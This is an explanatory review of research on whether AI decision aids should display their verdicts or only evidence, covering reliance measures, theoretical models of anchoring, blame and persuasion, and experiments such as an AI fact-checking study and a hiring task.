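# Showing or Withholding AI Recommendations: Effects on Human Judgment

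## Verdicts, evidence and reliance: the basic terms

A decision aid is a system that gives information or advice to a person who makes the final decision. For example, a risk-assessment program can estimate for a judge the chance that police will arrest a defendant again, and a pathology program can estimate how much of a tissue sample is tumour. The judge and the pathologist still decide, partly for legal reasons, since somebody has to answer for the result, and partly in the hope that a person and a program with different weaknesses will make fewer mistakes together than either would alone. Research on how people rely on such aids began with automation in aviation. It now covers medicine, lending, criminal justice and, since the spread of language models, almost any question people ask a computer.

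The designer of an aid must choose what it displays and when. The aid can show its own answer or only material relevant to the question. It can show an answer before the person has formed a view (the AI-first order) or only after the person has recorded one (human-first), and some aids give answers only in certain cases. These choices may change how often people are right, which mistakes they make, and how well they perform after the aid is removed.

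### From raw material to verdict

In a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) later reanalysed the experiment. Some participants saw only the review. Others also saw comparable reviews, or the words that most influenced a model's answer, but not the answer itself. The rest saw the answer, either alone or with highlighted words, examples, or a statement of the model's accuracy. The more information participants got from the model, the better they did and the more of its answers they accepted. But the model was so much better than the participants that always agreeing with it was close to the best anyone could do, so the experiment could hardly show whether people added anything of their own.

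A verdict is the aid's answer to the question the person must decide, such as "genuine" or "fake". An evidence-only aid finds, selects or orders relevant material without giving a verdict. An explanation gives the aid's reasons for a verdict, with or without the verdict itself. Many aids add a confidence value, which *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) defines as the model's own assessment of how likely its advice is to be accurate.

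Evidence and explanation are easy to confuse, because both may appear as highlighted text. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) separates them with two examples. If an AI is asked where Einstein was born and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader can check the answer there. If it is asked whether a film review is favourable and highlights the phrases that most influenced its answer, the reader still has to read the whole review to check the answer. People also seem to treat the two differently. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that participants who used the AI's explanations more tended to describe themselves as more reliant on the system, while those who used the underlying evidence more tended to describe themselves as less reliant. The first correlation was small (r = 0.26), and neither correlation shows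 whether the use or the reliance came first.

Fok and Weld use the term "evaluative" for a design between evidence and verdict, in which the aid presents evidence for and against several options but recommends none. How much this differs from a verdict depends on which evidence the aid selects. A reader who gets nine passages against a claim and one in its favour can guess what the aid would have answered.

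### A fact or a course of action

"This claim is false" and "detain the defendant" are both verdicts, but only the second is a recommendation, because it tells someone what to do. Decision theory, which Guo and colleagues apply to AI advice, distinguishes the state of the world, the action a person takes, and the payoff of that action in that state. A factual verdict concerns the state of the world, while a recommendation also contains a view about payoffs, often an unstated one.

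Two judges can agree on the facts and still reach different verdicts. Suppose a program puts a defendant's chance of re-arrest at 30%. A judge who thinks a wrongful release is three times as bad as a needless detention should detain whenever the chance exceeds 25%, so she detains. A colleague who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad should detain only above 50%, so he releases the same defendant. If the program displays only "detain" and the second judge overrides it, the court's records will not show whether he doubted the 30% estimate or disagreed with the weighing of harms behind the recommendation.

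Even a yes/no forecast depends on an unstated threshold of this kind. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, in which participants estimated a defendant's probability of re-arrest and separately predicted whether it would happen. No fixed cut-off linked the probability estimates to the yes/no predictions.

Researchers can say that someone was wrong to follow an aid only if they know the right answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, that the field has developed its measures mostly on classification tasks with a fixed correct answer. For personal and moral advice, there may be no such answer, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out. An experimenter can then measure how far advice moves people, but cannot directly test whether they should have moved.

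### Following and overriding in one hundred cases

Reliance is behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, so people may follow an aid they distrust or ignore one they trust. Overreliance means following the aid when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Complementarity means the person and the AI do better together than either does alone.

In a hypothetical set of 100 yes/no cases, the person and the aid are both right in 60, only the person is right in 10, only the aid is right in 20, and neither is right in 10. Alone, the person scores 70 and the aid 80. They disagree in 30 cases, where the person has to choose between the two answers. In the other 70, the aid's verdict matches the person's own answer, so we assume the person keeps it. These include the 10 cases in which both are wrong, where the verdict gives the person no sign of the error.

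A person who sides with the aid in half of the disagreements, with no skill at telling when it is right, gains 10 of the 20 cases in which only the aid is right and keeps 5 of the 10 in which only the person is right. Adding the 60 cases that both get right gives 75 correct answers. Always following the aid gives 80. Perfect discrimination, which means siding with the aid in exactly the 20 cases in which only it is right, gives 90. Complementarity requires at least 81.

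| How the person settles the 30 disagreements | Final score (of 100) | Right when the aid is right (80 cases) | Right when the aid is wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the aid | 70 | 75% | 50% |
| Follows it in half, at random | 75 | 87.5% | 25% |
| Always follows it | 80 | 100% | 0% |
| Follows it in 12 of the 20 cases where it alone is right, and in 2 of the 10 where the person alone is | 80 | 90% | 40% |
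| Discriminates perfectly | 90 | 100% | 50% |

Two people in this table score 80, so you can't tell them apart by accuracy alone. One adds nothing to the aid, which would score the same without them, and if the aid got worse, their score would fall too. The other catches 8 of the aid's 10 catchable mistakes but also rejects 8 of its good corrections, so they need to follow the aid more, while the first person needs to follow it less.

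A rise in accuracy is just as hard to interpret. If people go from following the aid half the time to always following it, their score rises from 75 to 80, but they are no better at spotting its errors. Schoeffer and colleagues make the point more generally in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*. Blind adherence can raise expected accuracy, and two changes to an aid can raise accuracy by the same amount even when one makes people follow it more and the other less. Interpretation also depends on the baseline. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes studies that test only whether the person and AI together beat the person alone. By that standard 75 is a success, although the aid alone would have scored 80.

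For this reason, many studies report results separately for cases where the aid is right and where it is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance, the study's overall measure, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). The overall gain is therefore not evidence that explanations helped participants tell good advice from bad.

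The measures for such splits start from the cases where the person's first answer differs from the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) explains that when the two already match, an observer cannot tell whether the person relied on the advice or simply thought the same. The person in the first row of the table ignores the aid completely and still agrees with it in 70 cases out of 100, which gives an agreement fraction of 70%. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the aid's answer. The person in the first row never does this, so their switch fraction is zero.

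In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer and colleagues (2023) split the disagreements further, by who was right. Of the cases where only the aid is right, relative AI reliance is the share in which the person switches to its answer. Of the cases where only the person is right, relative self-reliance is the share in which they keep their own answer. Both are 1 for someone who can always tell which answer is right. Of the two people who score 80, one has a relative AI reliance of 1 and a relative self-reliance of 0, and the other has 0.6 and 0.8.

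Guo and colleagues use the disagreements to separate the points people lose by following the aid too often or too seldom from those they lose by following it in the wrong cases. In the 100-case example, the person who follows the aid at random in half of the disagreements scores 75, and the maximum is 90. Someone with perfect judgment who could side with the aid only 15 times would choose 15 of the 20 cases where it is right and score 85. The first person therefore loses 5 points by siding with the aid too seldom and 10 by doing so in the wrong cases. When Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) on law-school admission questions, they found that participants followed the AI too often, but that this lowered their scores only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers in the wrong cases. Their main calculation sets the maximum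 too high because it assumes that the ideal decision-maker has hindsight, but a more cautious version supported the same conclusions. In the 100-case example, too, people could reach 90 only if something on the screen let them tell the aid's right answers from its wrong ones.

The word "overreliance" covers several measurements. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of their 22 studies took what they call the traditional view, which counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice as overreliance. On that count, the person who never follows the aid overrelies in the 10 cases where both were wrong from the start. Schemmer's measure leaves those cases out. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three further tests. Reliance may count as excessive if people accept advice more often than the advice is right, if they accept wrong advice more often than right advice, or if wrong advice sways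 people who were right more often than right advice sways people who were wrong. The random half-follower ends up with the aid's answer in 85 cases, while the aid is right in 80, and so overrelies by the first test but not by the other two. By Guo's definition, the same person underrelies, because they side with the aid in half of the disagreements and the aid is right in two thirds of them.

Fok and Weld object to grading reliance by outcomes. If two loan applicants have identical files and the aid gives the same forecast for both, but only one defaults, following the aid is right once and wrong once, even though the lender had no means of telling the cases apart. They prefer to ask whether the person went with their own judgment or the aid's, whichever was more likely to be right given what could be known at the time. In the 100 cases, a person who cannot tell the disagreements apart should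 follow the aid every time, even though this leads to 10 errors. Counting overreliance by outcome is still useful for locating errors, but it does not prove that anyone behaved foolishly.

### How far an estimate moves

Many judgments are numbers, and there a person can meet advice partway. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

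If a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees a program's figure of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight is 10/20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the person kept their first estimate, and 1 means that they fully adopted the advice. The weight is negative when people move away from the advice. It is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it can be extreme when the two are close. For example, a first estimate of 50, advice of 51 and a final answer of 53 give a weight of 3. Researchers often trim values outside the range from 0 to 1 to fit within it, which can mask the true size of the effect, according to Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) in *Stuck on Suggestions*.

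The typical weight people give advice is estimated at about 0.3, and the rational weight for well-meant, independent advice at roughly 0.5. The second figure assumes that the adviser is about as good as the person advised. According to *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a weight *w* implies that the person treats the advice as *w*/(1 − *w*) times as precise as their own first estimate. A weight of 0.3 therefore treats the advice as 0.43 times as precise. If an aid is four times as precise as its user, the justified weight is 0.8, so a user who moved halfway toward its advice would still be underusing it.

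This matters for anchoring, in which a first answer pulls a later judgment further than its information value justifies. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments of the 1970s, the anchor was an irrelevant number, so any pull was too much, but advice from a competent program deserves some weight. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate tumour-cell percentages in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a program's estimate on display. The final estimates depended nearly as much on the program's estimates as on the experts' own earlier ones, and they depended on the program more under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that this confirms anchoring bias. But the program also made the experts more accurate overall, so part of its influence was warranted, and a positive weight on its estimates cannot show how much. Another of their findings is harder to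 attribute to warranted reliance. In about 7% of the aided estimates, the expert had first been on the correct side of 25%, the level of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires, but moved to the wrong side, where the program's estimate was.

People can also anchor on their own first answer, which would produce underreliance. Most experiments are open to this because their measures need a first answer on record. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the standard format as an initial prediction, then the AI's advice, then a final decision. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 studies worked that way at least in part. Asking for an answer first is itself a form of cognitive forcing, a design step that makes people think before or while they use advice. These experiments therefore measure people who have already been made to think, and a clinician or clerk who sees the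 verdict from the start may act differently. Single-session measures also don't capture deskilling, the loss of unaided ability after a period of working with an aid.

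## What theory says about showing or hiding a verdict

A person who weighed all evidence perfectly would not, on average, decide worse after seeing an aid's verdict. The verdict might mislead them in a single case, but they would know how often the aid errs and give its answer the weight it deserved, even if that was none. So if people decide better when a designer hides the verdict, the reason must be how real people use verdicts.

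### The ideal reasoner

The statistician David Blackwell gave this argument its general form in the 1950s. In his sense, source A is more informative than source B if someone who has A could reproduce B by discarding or scrambling part of A. A is then at least as useful as B for every decision, however the person weighs the possible mistakes. Evidence with a verdict is more informative than the same evidence alone, because anyone can cover up the verdict. But Blackwell's comparison does not always rank a verdict alone against evidence alone. Nobody can reconstruct a case file from the word "detain", and the file may not be enough to reconstruct the verdict if the program also learned from thousands of past cases. If the program uses only the file, an ideal reasoner who has the file learns nothing new from the verdict.

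Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, split the effect of a verdict into two parts:

gain from seeing the verdict = value of its new information − cost of misusing it

The value of the new information in a verdict is what an ideal reasoner would gain from it, so it cannot be negative. The loss from misuse is how far the person's decision falls short of the ideal one. Hiding the verdict improves decisions only when this loss is greater than the value of the information.

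An aid's accuracy is a poor guide to how much new information it adds. Amin and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A physician and a program each detect 70% of the sick and wrongly flag 1% of the healthy. If the physician flags a patient and has no program to consult, the chance of disease is only 6.5%. If the program flags the same patient on different evidence, the chance rises to 83.1%. Either flag alone is nearly worthless because it would never lead to treatment, but the two together are valuable because they may justify treatment.

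### Counting the same evidence twice

If the program reads the same test results as the physician and reacts to them in the same way, its flag adds no information, and the correct figure is still 6.5%. But a physician who treats the two flags as independent opinions will arrive at 83.1%. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

In Amin and colleagues' model, the person and the aid each average a set of equally reliable clues, some of which they share. Suppose the person has 10 clues and the aid has 4, of which the person already knows 3. Someone who treats the aid's estimate as independent counts those 3 clues twice. If they have no other information, their expected squared error is 2% larger than without the aid, whereas an ideal reasoner would use the one new clue to reduce it by 9%. If the aid has 8 clues and the person knows 6 of them, double-counting still leaves the person's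 error about 7% lower than without the aid. So a person who double-counts can be harmed by a weak aid and helped by a stronger one, even though they already know three quarters of the aid's clues in both cases.

Amin and colleagues find that the best policy depends on this overlap. When it is low, even people who double-count benefit from seeing the verdict. When it is intermediate, a designer should show the verdict only if the aid is strong enough. When it is high, showing the verdict is never the best choice, and the designer should leave the decision to the person until the aid is good enough to make it without them.

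There is some evidence that experts fail to allow for the overlap between their own information and a program's predictions. A working paper by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz found this among radiologists, who also gave the program's information too little weight, according to the abstract quoted in a Marginal Revolution blog post, *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found the same underweighting among online participants who judged whether statements were true or false. They attribute almost all of it to participants' overconfidence in their own judgment, while the earlier paper attributed it to too little confidence in the AI. Whatever the cause, hiding the verdict cannot correct underweighting, because it reduces the weight to zero.

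### Anchoring and saved effort

Anchoring, in which a figure pulls people's judgment merely because they saw it first, would be a simple reason to withhold a verdict until they have answered. The pathologists who crossed the 25% line toward a program's estimate may have been anchored, though researchers dispute whether following a competent aid counts as anchoring.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people's first impressions of an AI aid last. The researchers asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse-gas figures against ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a figure "according to the AI", which the researchers had written themselves. The first three figures were all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the other half. The two groups did not treat the next seven figures differently, which is evidence against lasting first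 impressions of an aid. The experiment does not show whether each figure influenced how workers read its own table, because nobody read the tables without a suggested figure.

People may also follow an aid because checking it takes effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat overreliance as a choice. A person can solve the problem alone, check the aid's answer, or accept it without checking, and picks whichever option seems worth the effort. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking the answer much easier than solving the problem.

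Five studies with 731 participants used mazes to test when people rely too much on AI. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named the right one 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the named exit. Others also saw the AI's route highlighted, and whenever the AI was wrong, that route ran through a wall. Highlighting made no difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes. It reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, because following a line is much easier than searching the whole maze. Overreliance also fell when explanations were easier to check and when correct answers paid more.

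The highlighted route in these mazes is more like evidence than the highlighted phrases of a film review are, because participants can verify the route without redoing the task. An aid that only states its reasons may not save anyone work. Under the effort account, designers can therefore either hide the verdict, which removes the option of accepting it without effort, or show it with something quick to check, which preserves the information it provides.

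Beck and colleagues instead made it more work to disagree with the AI. Half of their workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to type rejected fewer figures, as the effort account predicts. They let more errors through but wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, but this gap disappeared in the regressions. The paper's abstract stresses the accepted errors, but the extra work did not make the workers less accurate overall.

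Beck and colleagues' results on pay give less support to the effort account. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference. They suggest that the bonus may have been too small, or that the workers were already trying as hard as they could. Their error counts fit the second explanation. Workers caught 82% of the misspelled figures but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules, and more effort does not help people who lack the knowledge to spot a mistake. Workers who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than enthusiasts, but four of the seven scored figures were wrong, which favoured the sceptics.

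### Conformity and fear of blame

Saving effort cannot easily explain why people follow an aid on questions they find trivial. *Turning Off Your Better Judgment* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2025) borrowed the design of classic experiments on social conformity. Across four studies, 1,445 online workers classified simple images, a task they could do perfectly without help. A substantial share still followed the AI when it was wrong. Participants' reported discomfort at disagreeing with the AI partly explained the effect, which suggests that some treated it as an authority they ought not to contradict.

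Participants conformed less when they thought their decisions had a large effect in real life. The effort account also predicts this, since higher stakes make checking more worthwhile. The discomfort measure favours the conformity account, but a correlation between discomfort and conformity is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes the discomfort. If conformity is the cause, hiding the verdict works because the person no longer has to contradict it.

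Someone may also disagree with an aid in private and follow it anyway, because departing from it is risky. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a judge who pays an extra price if he releases a defendant against a program's recommendation and the defendant offends again. Let D be the harm of a needless detention, R the harm of a wrongful release, and B the extra blame. Once the program has recommended detention, the judge detains whenever the chance of a new offence exceeds

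D / (D + R + B)

The judge in the earlier example, who thinks the two mistakes equally bad, releases the defendant whose risk is 30% if he has no blame to fear. If the blame for a wrongful release is twice as bad for him as the release itself, his threshold for detention drops from 50% to 25%. He then detains the same defendant, though his estimate of the danger and his view of the two harms haven't changed.

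McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, in some settings, fear of being blamed for going against a recommendation makes every possible recommendation worse than none. Without that fear, a recommendation that the decision-maker interprets correctly never hurts. They argue that the fear is often stronger in one direction. A judge may face scrutiny if a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody finds out what a detained defendant would have done. A doctor risks a malpractice suit by skipping a recommended test but risks little by ordering a needless one.

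They propose that the program stay silent on borderline cases. In one example, the judge and the program each hold a clue about the defendant on a scale from 0 to 1, and the chance of a new offence is the average of the two. Wrongful release and wrongful detention are equally harmful, but suppose blame makes a wrongful release twice as bad for the judge. If the program's clue is 0.6, the judge should release whenever his own clue is below 0.4, but fear of blame makes him release only below 0.07. If the program is silent whenever its clue is near the middle, he assumes 0.5 and releases below 0.5. He then releases a few defendants he should detain, but their chance of a new offence is close to even. His avoidable loss, meaning the harm his decisions do beyond what the best use of both clues would allow, falls to about a tenth of what it was. When the program's clue is 0.9, silence does more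 harm than showing it. A judge who sees the clue detains everyone, which is wrong only if his own clue is below 0.1. A judge who doesn't see it still releases everyone below 0.5, and his avoidable loss is 16 times as large.

Their model also implies that a court that already shows the judge a risk score should not add the word "detain", because the word adds no information and the judge could be blamed for ignoring it.

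The model does not test this theory of how judges behave. Albright's study of bail decisions comes closer to a test because it isolates the effect of the recommendation itself. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) reports a related hiring experiment that did not involve blame, but suggests that changing a recommendation can sometimes work better than hiding it. The algorithm had each applicant's personality type, while the participant knew the role. Recommendations designed to complement what participants knew led to better hiring than recommendations based simply on the algorithm's best predictions, and better hiring than either the participants or the algorithm achieved alone.

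### The price of hiding a verdict

If an aid is right 95% of the time and a person who sees only its evidence is right 82% of the time, hiding the verdict lowers accuracy by 13 percentage points compared with following it. In 1,000 decisions, that means 180 mistakes instead of 50. For someone who would otherwise follow the aid, hiding the verdict helps only on cases where the aid is less accurate than they are. This is also true in the example with shared clues, where double-counting does harm only if the aid has fewer clues than the person.

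Even if an aid is right 95% of the time on average, hiding its recommendation can improve accuracy in some cases. Suppose that the aid is right on 99% of 90 routine cases and on 59% of 10 unusual ones. If the person is right 82% of the time on both kinds, hiding the recommendation on the unusual cases raises combined accuracy from 95% to 97.3%. But cases that are hard for the aid may also be hard for people. If the person gets only 60% of the unusual cases right, hiding the recommendation on them raises combined accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. The designer therefore needs to know how accurate the person is on those particular cases, not just overall.

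Agarwal and colleagues turned this comparison into a practical rule for the fact-checking task. If an AI's probabilities are well calibrated, anyone who accepts its answer when its confidence is 90% will be right 90% of the time. The researchers compared participants' accuracy with the AI's at each level of AI confidence. When the AI was confident, participants who saw its assessment were right less often than the AI alone, so involving a person lowered accuracy. When the AI was uncertain, people did better than the AI, and its assessment added little to their own judgment.

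Agarwal and colleagues found, however, that when a person had to make every decision, showing the AI's probability on all cases was significantly better than hiding it. A signal with three levels, such as "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true", did about as well as the exact probability. Participants put in less effort when the AI's predictions were confident, which is a common argument for hiding them, but the information helped more than the reduced effort hurt.

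The AI in that experiment was GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, the best design would still leave some cases to people, though far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. They based this estimate on the earlier participants' results, so it assumes that people would respond to a given probability from the newer model as they did to the same probability from the older one.

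The break-even rule can fail when people follow an aid in one direction only. Suppose a judge always follows a recommendation to detain but uses his own judgment when the program recommends release. He then detains everyone that he or the program would have detained alone, including the needless detentions from both. As a result, he can be less accurate than either he or the program would be alone, even if the program is more accurate than he is.

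### Steering by choice of evidence

An aid, or whoever controls it, can still steer a person when its verdict is hidden. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which tests to order and which witnesses to call, but must report the full outcome honestly.

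With no investigation, the judge acquits all 100 defendants, because each is only 30% likely to be guilty. With an investigation that always reveals the truth, she convicts 30. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows how the investigation works, so she puts the chance of guilt at 50% for each of the 60 and convicts them all, even though nobody has made a false statement or concealed a result. The model assumes that she convicts when she is exactly undecided, but a prosecutor could avoid relying on this by implicating slightly fewer innocent people.

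The judge is no worse off than before, as the ideal-reasoner benchmark requires. Without the investigation, she was right about the 70 innocent defendants. With it, she is right about the 30 guilty people she convicts and the 40 innocent people she acquits, which is again 70. The investigation has raised the prosecutor's convictions from 0 to 60 without making the judge's decisions any more accurate. An investigation designed to help the judge would have made her right about all 100 defendants.

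Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that whatever the prosecutor can achieve with evidence, he can achieve with a bare recommendation to convict or acquit that the judge would be rational to follow. Replacing the recommendation with selected evidence therefore does not protect an ideal reasoner. The designer of an evidence-only aid is in the prosecutor's position when choosing what the aid searches for and which passages it puts first.

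Real users are also easier to mislead than the judge, who knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation. If she wrongly believed that his tests never implicated the innocent, he could choose tests that implicate everyone. She would then convict all 100 defendants, though only 30 are guilty. Double-counting also makes people easier to mislead. A reader who sees nine passages that all repeat one original report may take them for nine confirmations. Amin and colleagues point to earlier work that found a persuader can fully exploit this error.

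Steering works less well when the person doing it lacks information. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who does not know how common guilt is. In the original example, if only 20 of 100 defendants were guilty and the prosecutor designed his investigation for 30, it would implicate 20 guilty people and about 34 innocent ones. A judge who knew the true rate would put the chance of guilt at 37% and acquit everyone. A stricter standard of proof also limits the prosecutor. If 30 defendants were guilty but the judge convicted only when she was at least 90% sure, he could get no more than about 33 convictions, about 3 of them of innocent people.

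## Experiments comparing evidence with verdicts

In theory, hiding an AI's verdict helps only when people lose more by misusing it than they gain from its information. To measure both, an experiment has to show some people more of the same aid's output than others. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment, done at Google DeepMind with an AI fact-checker.

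### Ten displays from one fact-checker

Participants judged whether single sentences were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini had given to real users, and the researchers took the majority view of three trained fact-checkers as the right answer. Their AI, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, taking the most common verdict as its answer and the share of usable runs that agreed as its confidence. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. In a first wave of the study, 475 online workers without the AI's help were right 75.1% of the time.

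The workers outperformed the AI only where its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the unaided workers was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues wanted to know what to show people on these sentences.

The second wave had ten groups of about 72 workers, and each worker rated about 36 sentences. Everybody could search the web for themselves, and one group had no other aid. Another group saw the AI's search results, and another saw those results with the quotations the AI had selected. Six groups saw various combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence. The remaining group saw two full cases, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. All the aided groups read warnings that the material could mislead them.

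| What the workers saw | Accuracy on the 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% (calculated from the other figures) |
| Two opposed cases | 64.9% | no significant change | no significant change |

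Search results with quotations were the only display that raised overall accuracy significantly. They helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The paper gives two values for unaided accuracy. A figure caption gives 69.3%, which would make the gain 4 points. The statistical appendix gives 67.3%, which would make the gain 6 points, and the split between right and wrong verdicts matches the appendix to within rounding.

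Adding reasoning and a verdict produced the highest accuracy when the AI was right and the lowest when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. A verdict shown with a confidence score also led to significant overreliance. A verdict alone did not lead to significant overreliance, although accuracy when the AI was wrong was somewhat lower than without the verdict.

The evidence for overreliance is stronger than the evidence that quotations are the best display. The harm from combining reasoning with a verdict was statistically significant (p < .001). The gain from quotations had a p-value of .023, but a standard correction for comparing nine aided displays with the baseline would require a value below about .006. Quotations did significantly better than the display of two opposed cases and the verdict with confidence, but not significantly better than the other six displays.

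The AI had also selected the quotations during a run that ended in its usual verdict, so they were not a neutral sample. On 39.5% of the sentences, that verdict was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the passages may have been useful, or even correct, in cases where the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. Unlike the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the AI was not trying to push the workers either way, so the experiment does not show how workers would respond to quotations selected by someone with an interest in the answer.

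The group shown two opposing cases did about as well as people with no aid, whether the AI was right or wrong, and may have ignored the material. It was twice as long as any other display, and the researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides.

### Why the aid's accuracy matters

The figures in the table also suggest that quotations would do better than the display with reasoning and verdict when the AI was right less than about 74% of the time, and worse when it was right more often. This assumes that each display would have the same effects on other sentences, which is crude because people find some sentences easier than others. But Jain and colleagues found that some other displays did better than quotations where the AI was more confident.

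Older experiments fit this pattern fairly well. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reviews several of them. In Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, people did best when they saw the verdict, and the model was right 87% of the time. Carton and colleagues (2020) used a model that was less accurate than the people it advised, and neither its explanations nor its verdicts helped them. A 2020 experiment by Lai and colleagues fits less well, because explanations alone improved performance and adding verdicts did not improve it further.

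How long the DeepMind result holds also depends on the AI's accuracy. The 280 sentences were those on which a 2024 model did worse than ordinary online workers. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that, with a frontier model of mid-2026, far fewer cases would be worth leaving to people, which suggests that the same method would now select fewer sentences.

### Practice and pay

Jain and colleagues tested the quotations again with 264 workers to collect enough ratings for a majority vote. They let the AI decide the sentences on which it was confident and used the workers' majority vote for the other 280. This combination was right on 91.3% of all sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% for the same arrangement with the first wave's unaided workers. But people from the earlier waves could take part again, so the comparison mixes the effects of the quotations and practice.

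A later wave had about 471 people per group. By then many workers had practised on this task and on other teams' fact-checking tasks. Unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, and quotations no longer made a significant difference. The fullest display, which combined quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. When the AI decided the other sentences, overall accuracy was 90.3% with majority votes from unaided workers and 90.5% with majority votes from workers shown quotations. Most of the earlier two-point advantage may therefore have come from practice.

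Nobody assigned workers to practise or not, so the improvement could partly reflect weaker workers dropping out. In the later wave, the same person could also take part under several displays. Still, the AI and the sentences had not changed, and a display that had slightly helped people earlier no longer did.

A separate test offered workers a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus raised accuracy on items the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1% among workers without an aid, but it did not reduce overreliance among those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. Higher pay did reduce overreliance in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments. Extra effort may have helped more there because a highlighted route through a maze is quick to check, whereas a fact-checker may still be unsure after an hour of searching the web.

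### Reasons shown with a verdict

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested whether seeing an AI aid's reasoning makes it easier for people to overrule the aid when they know something it doesn't. Their 752 online participants played hiring managers. Each candidate had scores for education, experience and personality fit, and the correct decisions came from a formula that gave most weight to personality fit. Participants had to work out the pattern from ten past cases.

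In the first 20 rounds, neither the participants nor the AI had the candidate's personality score. In the next 20, the participants had it, and the researchers told them that the AI still did not. In every round, participants decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again. Some saw only the recommendation, some also saw a short explanation of the AI's reasoning, and some also saw a long explanation in which three lines of reasoning all led to the same recommendation.

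The reasoning made people follow the AI more, even when they knew what it was missing. In the last 20 rounds, final decisions matched the AI's recommendation 77.3% of the time without reasoning, 81.3% with short reasoning and 81.7% with long reasoning. Learning the personality scores raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points in the group that saw only the recommendation, compared with 16.2 points with short reasoning and 15.0 points with long reasoning.

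Chen and colleagues interpret the smaller gains as a sign that human knowledge was crowded out, but some of the shortfall may come from a higher starting score. They also report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first 20 rounds, when the AI's advice was better than the participants' own judgment. A group that starts higher has less to gain later, even if it uses its new knowledge equally well. The higher rate of agreement in the later rounds is more direct evidence of crowding out, because it does not depend on the starting point. The effect appeared even though everyone had already committed to an answer.

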